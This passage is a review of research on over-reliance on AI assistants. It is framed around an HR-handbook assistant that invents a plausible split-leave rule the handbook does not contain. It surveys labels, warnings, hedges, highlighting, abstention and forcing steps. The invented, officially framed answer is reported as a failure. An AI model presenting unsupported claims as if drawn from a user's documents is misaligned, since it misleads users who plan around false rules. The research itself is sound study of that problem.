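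Suppose the assistant would state the rule without seeing any of the handbook. BLIP's definition then implies that every sentence can be removed, so the minimal set is empty. From an empty set, the employee could conclude that the answer did not depend on the handbook. Unlike the test in *Cited but Unused*, this check doesn't need a date or other number to change. But an empty set would not show that the handbook lacks the statement, because the handbook may also contain something the model can state without it, such as a legal minimum.

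### Labels for quotation, summary and inference

A label can show the reader what kind of check a sentence needs. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to link each sentence of its answer to sentences in the documents and to label the connection as quotation, compression (summarising) or inference. A reader can check a quotation by comparing the words, but has to think about whether an inference follows. Models were good at identifying quotations and much worse at identifying inferences, which are also harder for a reader to check.

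All three labels are for sentences that have a source in the documents. The researchers took the labels from an earlier scheme that also had the category "Other", which they dropped because it was rare and vaguely defined. Experts preparing the training examples revised or discarded answers that the cited sentences did not fully support. The examples therefore taught the model to connect every sentence to a document, and none showed it how to mark a sentence that came from learned knowledge. If such a model produced the split-leave rule, "inference" would be the closest label, and the employee might think the handbook implies the rule.

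The labels "from your handbook" and "from general knowledge" might be more useful to her. Kim and colleagues, Jain and colleagues and *PaperTrail* did not test such labels, so their results can only suggest how people might respond. "General knowledge" would apply both to the explanation of "vest", which she can reasonably accept, and to the split-leave rule, which she should check. She would still have to judge whether general sources could contain the answer.

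The labels would also need to be accurate. Suppose an assistant makes 100 statements and the handbook supports 70 of them. The labelling software correctly marks 24 of the 30 unsupported statements as general knowledge, but it also marks 7 of the supported ones that way. "From your handbook" then appears on the other 69 statements, including 6 that the handbook does not support. About 9% of the statements with that label are unsupported, compared with 30% of all the statements. But if the label reassures people as citations do, the employee may be less likely to check those 6 statements than if there were no labels.

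An experiment could measure both effects by showing labels to some people and not to others, and by making a few of the labels wrong. It would need questions that the handbook doesn't answer, some with true answers and some with false ones. Otherwise researchers could not distinguish people who use the labels to decide what to check from people who reject everything marked "general knowledge".

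## Telling users what the assistant does not know

An assistant can warn the employee that it may not have the answer, whether or not it labels the source of each statement. These warnings range from small print under every reply to a statement that the handbook doesn't cover her question. More specific warnings usually require the system to have more information.

| Message | Example for the split-leave question | What the system must know |
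|---|---|---|
| Standing warning | "This assistant can make mistakes." | Nothing about this answer |
| Description of failures | "This assistant is often wrong about special arrangements." | How often it errs on each type of question, and which type this is |
| Uncertainty in words | "I'm not sure, but it seems you can split your leave." | How likely the answer is to be right |
| Highlighting | "two weeks" in red | Which parts of the answer are doubtful |
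| Abstention | "The handbook doesn't say." | Whether the handbook settles the question |

To abstain, an assistant has to judge whether the handbook answers the question, whereas hedges and highlights depend on how likely its own answer is to be true. An assistant could be certain that the handbook doesn't answer the question and still have no idea what the company allows.

### A warning on every answer

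In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested ChatGPT's standard warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis for each case. The students then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and they could change their answer. One group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

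Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it. The experiment can't rule out a sizeable effect, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT's feedback so little weight that a warning could hardly lower it. The students' weight of advice was 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice. Neither diagnosis was wrong, so the experiment measured how much the students relied on the feedback but not whether that reliance was appropriate.

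Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed evidence. They cite an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a message about the source of information made people more sceptical of AI in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements. A standing warning likewise does not help the employee decide which answer to check, because it appears under both "twelve weeks" and the split-leave rule.

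### Describing where the assistant fails

A developer who has tested a system can tell users which kinds of question it gets wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tried this with 225 people in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Each person judged whether 30 hotel reviews were genuine, labelled 30 satellite images or identified 30 birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers plus a short description of the AI's record beside the ten items it was bad at. For example, beside a review with more than three exclamation marks, they read that the AI was 20% accurate for that type.

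The simulated AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items and only three of the ten weak ones, although the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate overall.

People who saw the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, by roughly 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. People who saw only the AI's answers were not significantly more accurate than people working alone. However, the descriptions did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with the AI's answers alone in any task. On satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate, the three groups did equally well.

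The descriptions worked partly by making people more willing to follow the AI on items that had no description. On reviews, this accounted for most of the gain. People did no better on the reviews that came with a warning, even though when an AI is right 20% of the time on a two-way choice, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override the AI. On birds, the warning helped with two similar woodpeckers. People could tell these apart by themselves, but the AI's answers misled them when there was no description.

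The employee has no answer of her own to fall back on. Reading that the assistant is often wrong about special arrangements wouldn't settle whether she can split her leave, but she would know which of its answers to check with HR.

Such a description requires testing the assistant on many questions of each type, and the software must then recognise the type of each new question. Topics are fairly easy to recognise. But to recognise a question that the handbook doesn't answer, the software must notice that the answer is missing, and the assistant could then simply tell the user that.

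### Putting uncertainty into words

A language model's internal probabilities contain some information about which of its answers are right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information users miss. Across several experiments, 301 people read a model's answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

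For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the model's confidence from the probability it gave to each option. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". Between a right answer and a wrong one, the models had higher confidence in the right one 75% to 78% of the time. For people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was 59% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. These people also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

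In a second round, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths, stating that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People were more confident in an answer when the wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then picked out the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more accurately and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Learning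 that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone like the employee, who can ask HR.

These models are old, and newer ones may produce better estimates. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that uncertainty is harder to compute for language models than for earlier predictive systems. A bird classifier gives one probability per species, whereas a language model can phrase the same rule in many ways, each with its own probability.

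The choice of phrase also affects reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers introduced with "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on those introduced with "I'm pretty certain it's" 80%. A system that accurately estimates how likely its answer is to be correct could still mislead users by choosing the wrong one of two similar phrases.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

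Before the experiment on explanations and sources, some of the same researchers tested hedges. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictitious search assistant, which were based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot and were right for half the questions. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Everyone could search the internet.

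| Group | Final answers that matched the AI's | Correct final answers | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | – |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |

Only the first-person hedges significantly changed agreement and accuracy compared with the AI without hedges. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, which weakens the evidence for favoring the first person.

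The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. It could still help, because people who doubted the assistant could do better by searching for themselves. Participants without AI, 93% of whom searched the internet, got 74% of answers right. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

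An exploratory analysis split the results by whether the assistant was right. When the assistant was wrong, people in the first-person group answered correctly 52% of the time if the reply had a hedge and 44% if it did not. When the assistant was right, their accuracy was only slightly lower with a hedge (89% against 92%). Impersonal hedges had larger effects in both directions, raising accuracy from 33% to 48% when the assistant was wrong and lowering it from 95% to 83% when it was right. First-person hedges may have made people warier of all the system's answers, including those without a hedge.

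People also more often thought that the question was hard or that the sources disagreed when the hedge was impersonal, and more often blamed the AI's limits when it was in the first person. Neither phrasing fits the handbook case well. "It's not clear whether you can split your leave" suggests that the handbook is vague about splitting leave, when it doesn't mention it.

### Highlighting the doubtful parts

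Highlighting can point to a single doubtful detail, unlike a hedge, which applies to a whole reply. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighting on people choosing cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length.

In one experiment, 90 people used either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. The AI users took about half as long and did just as well on four routine comparisons. On the fifth, the tool often gave the wrong cargo space for a Toyota 4Runner, and its users chose the right car 47% of the time, compared with 93% for search engine users. Nobody who received a wrong reply tried another query, and the AI users rated their results as equally reliable.

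In the second experiment, 120 people used one of three versions of an AI tool that showed them measurements. The first version used plain text, the second coloured a number red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and the third also coloured the other numbers green. On a comparison that the tool tended to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red only and 58% with both colours.

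Most of the improvement came from people asking again. In the two groups with colours, 31 people began the difficult comparison with a query that covered both cars and both measurements, and 15 of them then asked again. On an easy comparison, 5 of 24 did.

The conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult comparison. Wrong numbers therefore tended to be shown in red, and a second query tended to return the right ones. But the employee who asks again about split leave may get the same invented rule.

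Probabilities are also easier to interpret for a single figure, such as a car's cargo space, than for a sentence. A model may split its probability between "blocks" and "periods" even though either word would express the same rule, or give a high probability to "two weeks" because many companies use that minimum. Spatharioti and colleagues cite programming research in which highlights based on how likely people were to edit a piece of code worked better than highlights based on the model's probabilities.

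### Less overreliance without better reliance

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three of these approaches with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, read advice generated with GPT-4o and then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was right half the time. One group saw the advice as it was, and the others saw one of three modified versions:

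- A disclaimer reminded them to verify the information because the assistant might not know their full context.
- Highlighting marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
- An implicit answer made the argument but left out the conclusion, so people had to work out which answer it supported.

The table shows how people responded when the advice on a logic question differed from their first answer. The last two columns are estimates of how often they would correctly follow or ignore the advice if these acceptance rates held for assistants of different accuracy.

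| Advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right choices if the advice is right 50% of the time | Right choices if it is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 66% | 56% | 55% | 62% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 64% | 68% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 57% | 54% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting clearly reduced overreliance, with people accepting much less of the wrong advice. They also seem to have accepted less of the right advice, although that drop could be due to chance. Based on these averages, highlighting would help slightly with an assistant that is right half the time and do harm with one that is right 80% of the time.

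A message can thus reduce overreliance without making reliance more appropriate. If a message led the employee to reject every answer, her overreliance would fall to zero, but she would reject all the right ones too. Highlighting made people more doubtful in general (their signal detection bias moved from −0.28 to 0.13) but hardly any better at telling which advice to doubt (their sensitivity rose only from 0.26 to 0.36).

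The disclaimer seems to have done both. It raised Bo and colleagues' overall measure, the acceptance rate for right advice divided by the rate for wrong advice, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). But this was the only one of twelve such comparisons in the experiment to reach significance, counting three ways of scoring the jars, so it may well be a fluke. Participants also couldn't do what the disclaimer suggested, because the researchers had asked them not to consult other sources.

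If the effect is real, it may differ from the result with the medical students because there was more overreliance for a warning to correct. People in this experiment accepted more than half of the wrong advice on logic questions, whereas the students rarely changed their diagnoses. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a fixed disclaimer after a while.

None of the versions significantly improved the ratio on the jars. When the researchers left out the final calculation, people had to do arithmetic to work out the advice, and some apparently didn't bother. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, people used 67% of the helpful advice instead of 91%, and 57% of the unhelpful advice instead of 85%.

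People also judged their own decisions poorly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they made the right choice.

### Saying that the handbook is silent

The assistant can say that the handbook doesn't mention split leave without estimating whether the company allows it, but only if it has seen enough of the handbook. If the software retrieved only five passages, the assistant can accurately say that it found nothing about splitting leave in those passages. The employee then also knows that the rest of the handbook may be worth checking.

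People seem to understand when an assistant says it does not know something. In Kaate and colleagues' study, participants almost always answered correctly when the persona admitted that the data were missing and invented nothing.

Companies may fear that users will dislike an assistant that declines to answer. None of the experiments in this section tested that directly, but several recorded how people rated less assertive assistants. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges reduced people's wish to use the system but hardly changed their beliefs about its competence and honesty. One participant complained that it was "very non-committal". All three versions tested by Bo and colleagues lowered ratings of helpfulness. Coloured numbers did not significantly change ratings in the car experiment, and neither did descriptions of failures in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment.

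A lower rating is sometimes warranted. Kim and colleagues' assistant was wrong half the time, so people had good reason to want it less. Abstention may also make the remaining answers more useful. Cabrera and colleagues' participants were more likely to follow the AI when an item had no warning, and the employee might likewise learn that the assistant's answers from the handbook are dependable. This would work only if the assistant rarely declined questions it could answer from the handbook.

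An employer may still prefer an assistant that always has an answer. Blanchard and colleagues think an organisation's assistant is unlikely to tell users that it has no source data, even though such statements are among the cues that have changed behaviour in experiments.

### A reply in two parts

An assistant that refuses to go beyond the handbook also withholds useful knowledge, such as the meaning of "vest". It could first say that the handbook does not cover the question, then offer general knowledge, labelled as such.

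For split leave, the reply might read: "The handbook doesn't mention splitting parental leave. Some employers allow it, but I can't tell whether yours does. HR can confirm." Unlike in the original reply, the assistant here makes a claim only about employers in general. It also leaves out the two-week minimum and one-year limit that made the invented rule look official.

The main objection to admitting a gap and then offering general knowledge is that people may remember the answer and forget the admission. Kaate and colleagues' participants did worse when an invented answer accompanied the admission. However, the program presented its invented answers as the persona's own views, so clearly labelled general knowledge might mislead fewer people. Hedged answers can also mislead. When Kim and colleagues' assistant gave a wrong answer with a first-person hedge, people answered correctly 52% of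 the time, compared with 65% for people who answered the same questions without AI.

These results favour choosing the type of reply question by question. The two-part reply suits a question about the meaning of "vest", where general knowledge is enough to act on. When the answer depends on the company's own practice and a mistake would be serious, it is safer to say that the handbook does not cover the question and refer the employee to HR. If the assistant adds general knowledge, it should probably keep it short, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at judging the answers.

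### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published guidelines allow such replies. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version includes expressing uncertainty, and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions, among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an update on August 18, 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If the employee asked how long each block of leave must be, her question would contain an unsupported premise, because the handbook doesn't say that she can take leave in blocks.

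The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and actual models do not always match it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star" towards which OpenAI is still adjusting its systems. According to OpenAI, most of the Model Spec consists of guidelines that developers and users can override, so how a handbook assistant behaves may depend heavily on the employer that sets it up. The employer could instruct the assistant to point out gaps and label general knowledge, or to give short, confident answers that do neither.

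Microsoft presents first-person hedges as a way to reduce overreliance, citing Kim and colleagues. It also warns that such measures can backfire and asks developers to test them with their actual users. One of its sample phrases is "I am 60% confident that...", but Kim and colleagues' experiment did not include wording of this kind. The number would be informative only if about 60% of the answers it introduced were right. For unwritten company rules, a developer could check this only by asking HR departments what their rules are.

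## Adding steps before the user accepts an answer

The employee can skim past a warning, so some designs make her do something before she can accept an answer, such as writing down her own. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" prompt doctors to reconsider a first impression. Bo and colleagues used another cognitive forcing function when they left out the conclusion of an argument.

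### Three steps tested on photos of meals

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two simple designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and three others added a step:

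- **Answer first:** people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Ask:** the suggestion appeared only if people clicked a button.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI, simple designs | AI with a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
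| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The steps reduced overreliance without raising overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people with a step still did much worse than people who had no AI. When the AI was right, the averages imply that people with a step chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the simple designs.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked the most effective designs least. The evidence is a correlation. Participants who trusted the AI less and wanted to use it less did better when it was wrong, perhaps because people who distrust an AI check it more. Comparing the designs gives weaker support. People rated the steps as more complex, but they did not trust the system significantly less or want to use it significantly less. The three steps also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show which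 worked best or which people liked least.

The steps would affect the employee differently. Having to ask for advice would change nothing, because she already does that whenever she types a question to the assistant. She would learn nothing about split leave by waiting 30 seconds. If she had to answer first, she would at least go to the handbook, where she could notice that the information is missing.

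### Replies based on HR documents

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested steps of this kind on people who had the source document in front of them. Thirty-four employees of the researchers' own company each completed eight tasks, for a total of 272. In each task they played a support agent, read a conversation that ended with a customer's question about benefits or travel, and wrote the next reply. The screen showed an HR document, about 555 words long on average, and a reply suggested by a language model.

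The researchers picked four questions that the model had answered accurately and four to which it had given a plausible answer that the document did not support. In one of the unsupported cases, which was very close to the employee's problem, the customer asked how many days of maternity leave she would get, and the document did not say. The researchers' reference answer was that the agent didn't know and the customer should speak to her manager.

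Each participant worked with one kind of step, which appeared in half of their tasks:

- **Write first:** they wrote a reply before seeing the AI's, then submitted either one or a combination.
- **Read first:** they saw the document before the rest of the task.
- **Highlighting:** colours marked the sentences in the document that were closest in meaning to the AI's reply.

| Average result | Accurate suggestion | Hallucinated suggestion |
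|---|---|---|
| Replies that used the AI's text | 92% | 13% |
| Quality of the reply (out of 6) | 5.77 | 4.34 |

The quality score came from six yes-or-no questions about whether the reply was faithful to the document, accurate and complete. No step significantly reduced the use of hallucinated text or the loss of quality that came with it. The paper's introduction says the steps improved quality overall, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). With so few participants, the study could have missed a useful effect. There was also little overreliance to reduce, possibly because the documents were short and the researchers had told participants to check the AI's replies against them. The model, Flan-T5-XXL, is very old, and text made up by a current model may be harder to spot.

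Copying hallucinated text would explain only about half of the drop in quality, even if every reply that used it had scored zero. The same four questions always came with hallucinated suggestions, so those questions may have been harder. Accurate suggestions also gave people good replies to copy.

One participant complained that the highlighting nearly always missed the passage with the answer. For a question like the one about maternity leave, no such passage exists, so highlighting can only mark sentences that resemble the AI's reply. This might make an unsupported reply look supported.

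Participants who wrote their own reply before seeing the AI's did not always stick with it when it was right, either. One participant first wrote, "I am sorry but I do not have that information," but after seeing the AI's hallucinated reply, told the customer to sign up for benefits with a new employer.

### Keeping both answers

Some participants kept the AI's reply and added their own. In a task about hotel bookings for personal travel, the AI wrongly replied that the customer could use the corporate credit card. One participant copied this reply and wrote the correct instruction after it, to book with a personal credit card, so the customer would have received both answers.

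Ashktorab and colleagues write that users often appended AI text to replies that were already correct, even when the two conflicted. But hallucinated text appeared in only about 18 of the 136 replies where it was offered, and the researchers describe five ways people used it, so appending it to a correct reply can't have been common in this experiment. Writing a reply first may encourage appending, since people may not want to throw away what they have just written.

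RAIR and RSR assume that a user ends up with either her own answer or the assistant's, so they have no category for a reply that combines the two. When a reply contains both the correct instruction and the AI's false statement, a scorer who looks for the correct instruction will conclude that the participant resisted bad advice, but one who looks for the false statement will count the reply as overreliance. This problem doesn't arise with multiple-choice questions.

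To measure combined replies, researchers need to record separately whether the reply kept the correct statement and whether it included the unsupported one. Counting clicks on a copy button is not enough. Human raters found AI text in 142 of the 272 replies, but the participant had never pressed the button in 45 of those 142.

The paper also reports that overreliers wrote worse replies than other participants, but its categories are doubtful. It classes 19 people as underreliers, even though participants ignored accurate suggestions only about 11 times in total. It also classes six of those 19 as overreliers.

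### Questioning the assistant's plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested adding steps before users accept longer texts. Their 214 participants reviewed five AI drafts, most based on a source document such as a set of product reviews or meeting minutes. Each draft came with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the plans contained an error, which carried over into the draft.

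One group had to identify an assumption behind part of the plan. Another had to say what would happen if an important part of the plan changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

Overreliance was lowest with the question about assumptions and highest with the what-if question. This was the only significant difference, so neither question differed significantly from having no step. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the question about assumptions. However, in an analysis that accounted for differences between people and tasks, that question was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no step (odds ratio 0.45). This conflict makes it hard to recommend either question. Participants found the what-if question more helpful. People can also answer both questions without opening the source document, so neither reliably reveals a gap in a handbook.

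### A button for checking

Some designs both prompt users to check an answer and make checking easier. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant, which then gave them false information. For example, it said that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant's style was either more or less conversational. One group could click a button to see whether evidence supported the reply, a second had to click it to continue, a third saw only a small warning icon, and a fourth saw neither the button nor the icon.

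People trusted the more conversational assistant more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. Checking made the false information seem less credible. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the university's account of the study, reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those with the optional button used it.

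People who chose to click may already have had doubts, so some of the difference in the optional group may not be due to the check. The required button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click. But the assistant's information was always false, so the experiment can't show whether checking would also have lowered trust in true answers.

An optional button also does little for people who never check, such as almost a third of the participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Requiring them to press it would make them check, but the check would settle the employee's question only if it used a source besides the handbook.

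### Who pays for the extra step

Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. They expect an explanation to reduce overreliance only when it makes checking easier. A forcing step usually leaves the check as hard as before and makes everyone do more work, including people whose answer was right. One participant in Ashktorab and colleagues' study objected to writing first, saying that editing someone else's text is easier than starting from scratch.

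In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured the time added by having people answer before they see the AI's advice. In their second experiment, 316 people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give to sick aliens. The AI's advice was wrong or second-best on about 40% of the puzzles. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice immediately took 41 seconds per puzzle and followed 59% of the poor advice. Those who answered first took 55 seconds and followed 44% of it, but were not significantly more accurate. At these rates, answering first would add about 23 minutes over 100 puzzles and people would follow poor advice six fewer times, which is nearly four extra minutes for each time avoided. Without time pressure, the two groups did not differ significantly in speed or overreliance.

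An added step can take one person's time and benefit someone else. Ashktorab and colleagues' participants did the kind of work that produces training data for HR assistants, so a careful reply would benefit employees who ask questions later. If the employee writes to HR about her own leave, she benefits, but somebody in HR has to answer. If 200 employees asked about split leave and each reply took five minutes, HR would spend almost 17 hours on a question that one added sentence in the handbook could settle.

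Adding a step may also help some users more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Those who enjoy it more followed wrong suggestions 77% of the time without an added step and 57% with one. Those who enjoy it less followed them 50% of the time without a step and 37% with one. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the drops were similar in size (20 and 13 percentage points), so this is weak evidence of a real difference between the groups.

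### Repeated use

These experiments with forcing steps lasted about 15 minutes to an hour, so they can't show whether the steps still work after months of use. People might learn to click through them. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians as one way forcing steps can backfire.

People may also rely more on the AI when a task lacks a step that their other tasks include. On tasks without their step, Ashktorab and colleagues' write-first group used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% for the highlighting group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but the researchers suspect that people were making up for the effort of writing first. Similarly, when there was no time pressure in Swaroop and colleagues' study, people followed poor advice more often on puzzles that showed it immediately if other puzzles made them answer first or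 gave no advice.

In the month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake and discussed their judgements with an AI. Their performance improved by 21% on average during the assisted sessions, but by the fourth week their unassisted performance on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The study did not test adding steps before users accept an answer, but its results are another reason for caution, because a gain within a session may not carry over to later unassisted work.

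### When a step is worth its time

A check is worth making if it saves more than it costs:

error rate × cost of an error × chance that the check finds it > minutes spent × value of a minute

Suppose a minute of the employee's time is worth $1. As before, there is a 60% chance that the split-leave rule is false, and planning around a false rule would cost her $1,000. All these figures are invented.

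| Statement | Check | Error rate | Cost of an error | Chance of finding it | Expected saving | Cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave lasts twelve weeks" | Open the cited page (1 minute) | 2% | $1,000 | 90% | $18 | $1 |
| Meaning of "vest" | Write to HR (10 minutes) | 2% | $50 | 95% | $0.95 | $10 |
| Split leave | Wait for the reply (30 seconds) | 60% | $1,000 | 0% | $0 | $0.50 |
| Split leave | Write to HR (10 minutes) | 60% | $1,000 | 95% | $570 | $10 |

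Waiting is the easiest step to add, but it doesn't help with the split-leave rule. Like the payments for accuracy in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, it may make the user more careful but gives her no new information.

Searching the handbook can't show that the rule is false either, but finding nothing may lead her to write to HR, who can. If she searches for five minutes, finds nothing, and then has a 50% chance of writing to HR, the search saves $285 on average. The searching costs $5, and the writing costs an average of $5.

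The formula doesn't count right answers that people reject because of an added step. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the steps raised correct choices by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and apparently lowered them by about 5 points when it was right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, such a step helps overall only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time, and the time the step takes raises that threshold. The threshold is rough because the 5-point loss is small and uncertain.

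An employer can save a lot of time by requiring a check only where it is likely to matter. Suppose 5 of an assistant's 100 answers are like the split-leave rule and 95 are like the meaning of "vest". Sending all 100 to HR would save $2,940 and take $1,000 worth of employees' time, while sending only the five would save $2,850 and take $50 worth.

Ashktorab and colleagues recommend adding steps only when the AI is not very confident. For a handbook assistant, it would be better to add them when the handbook doesn't support the answer, since a model can be confident about an invented rule. Whether to add steps could also depend on the user. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues looked at people under time pressure who received a mix of formats. On hard puzzles, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy from 55% to 70% among those who tended to overrely, while the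 others were just as accurate, and faster, when they saw the advice immediately.

But showing steps on only a few answers could make the employee less likely to question an invented rule that the software failed to flag.
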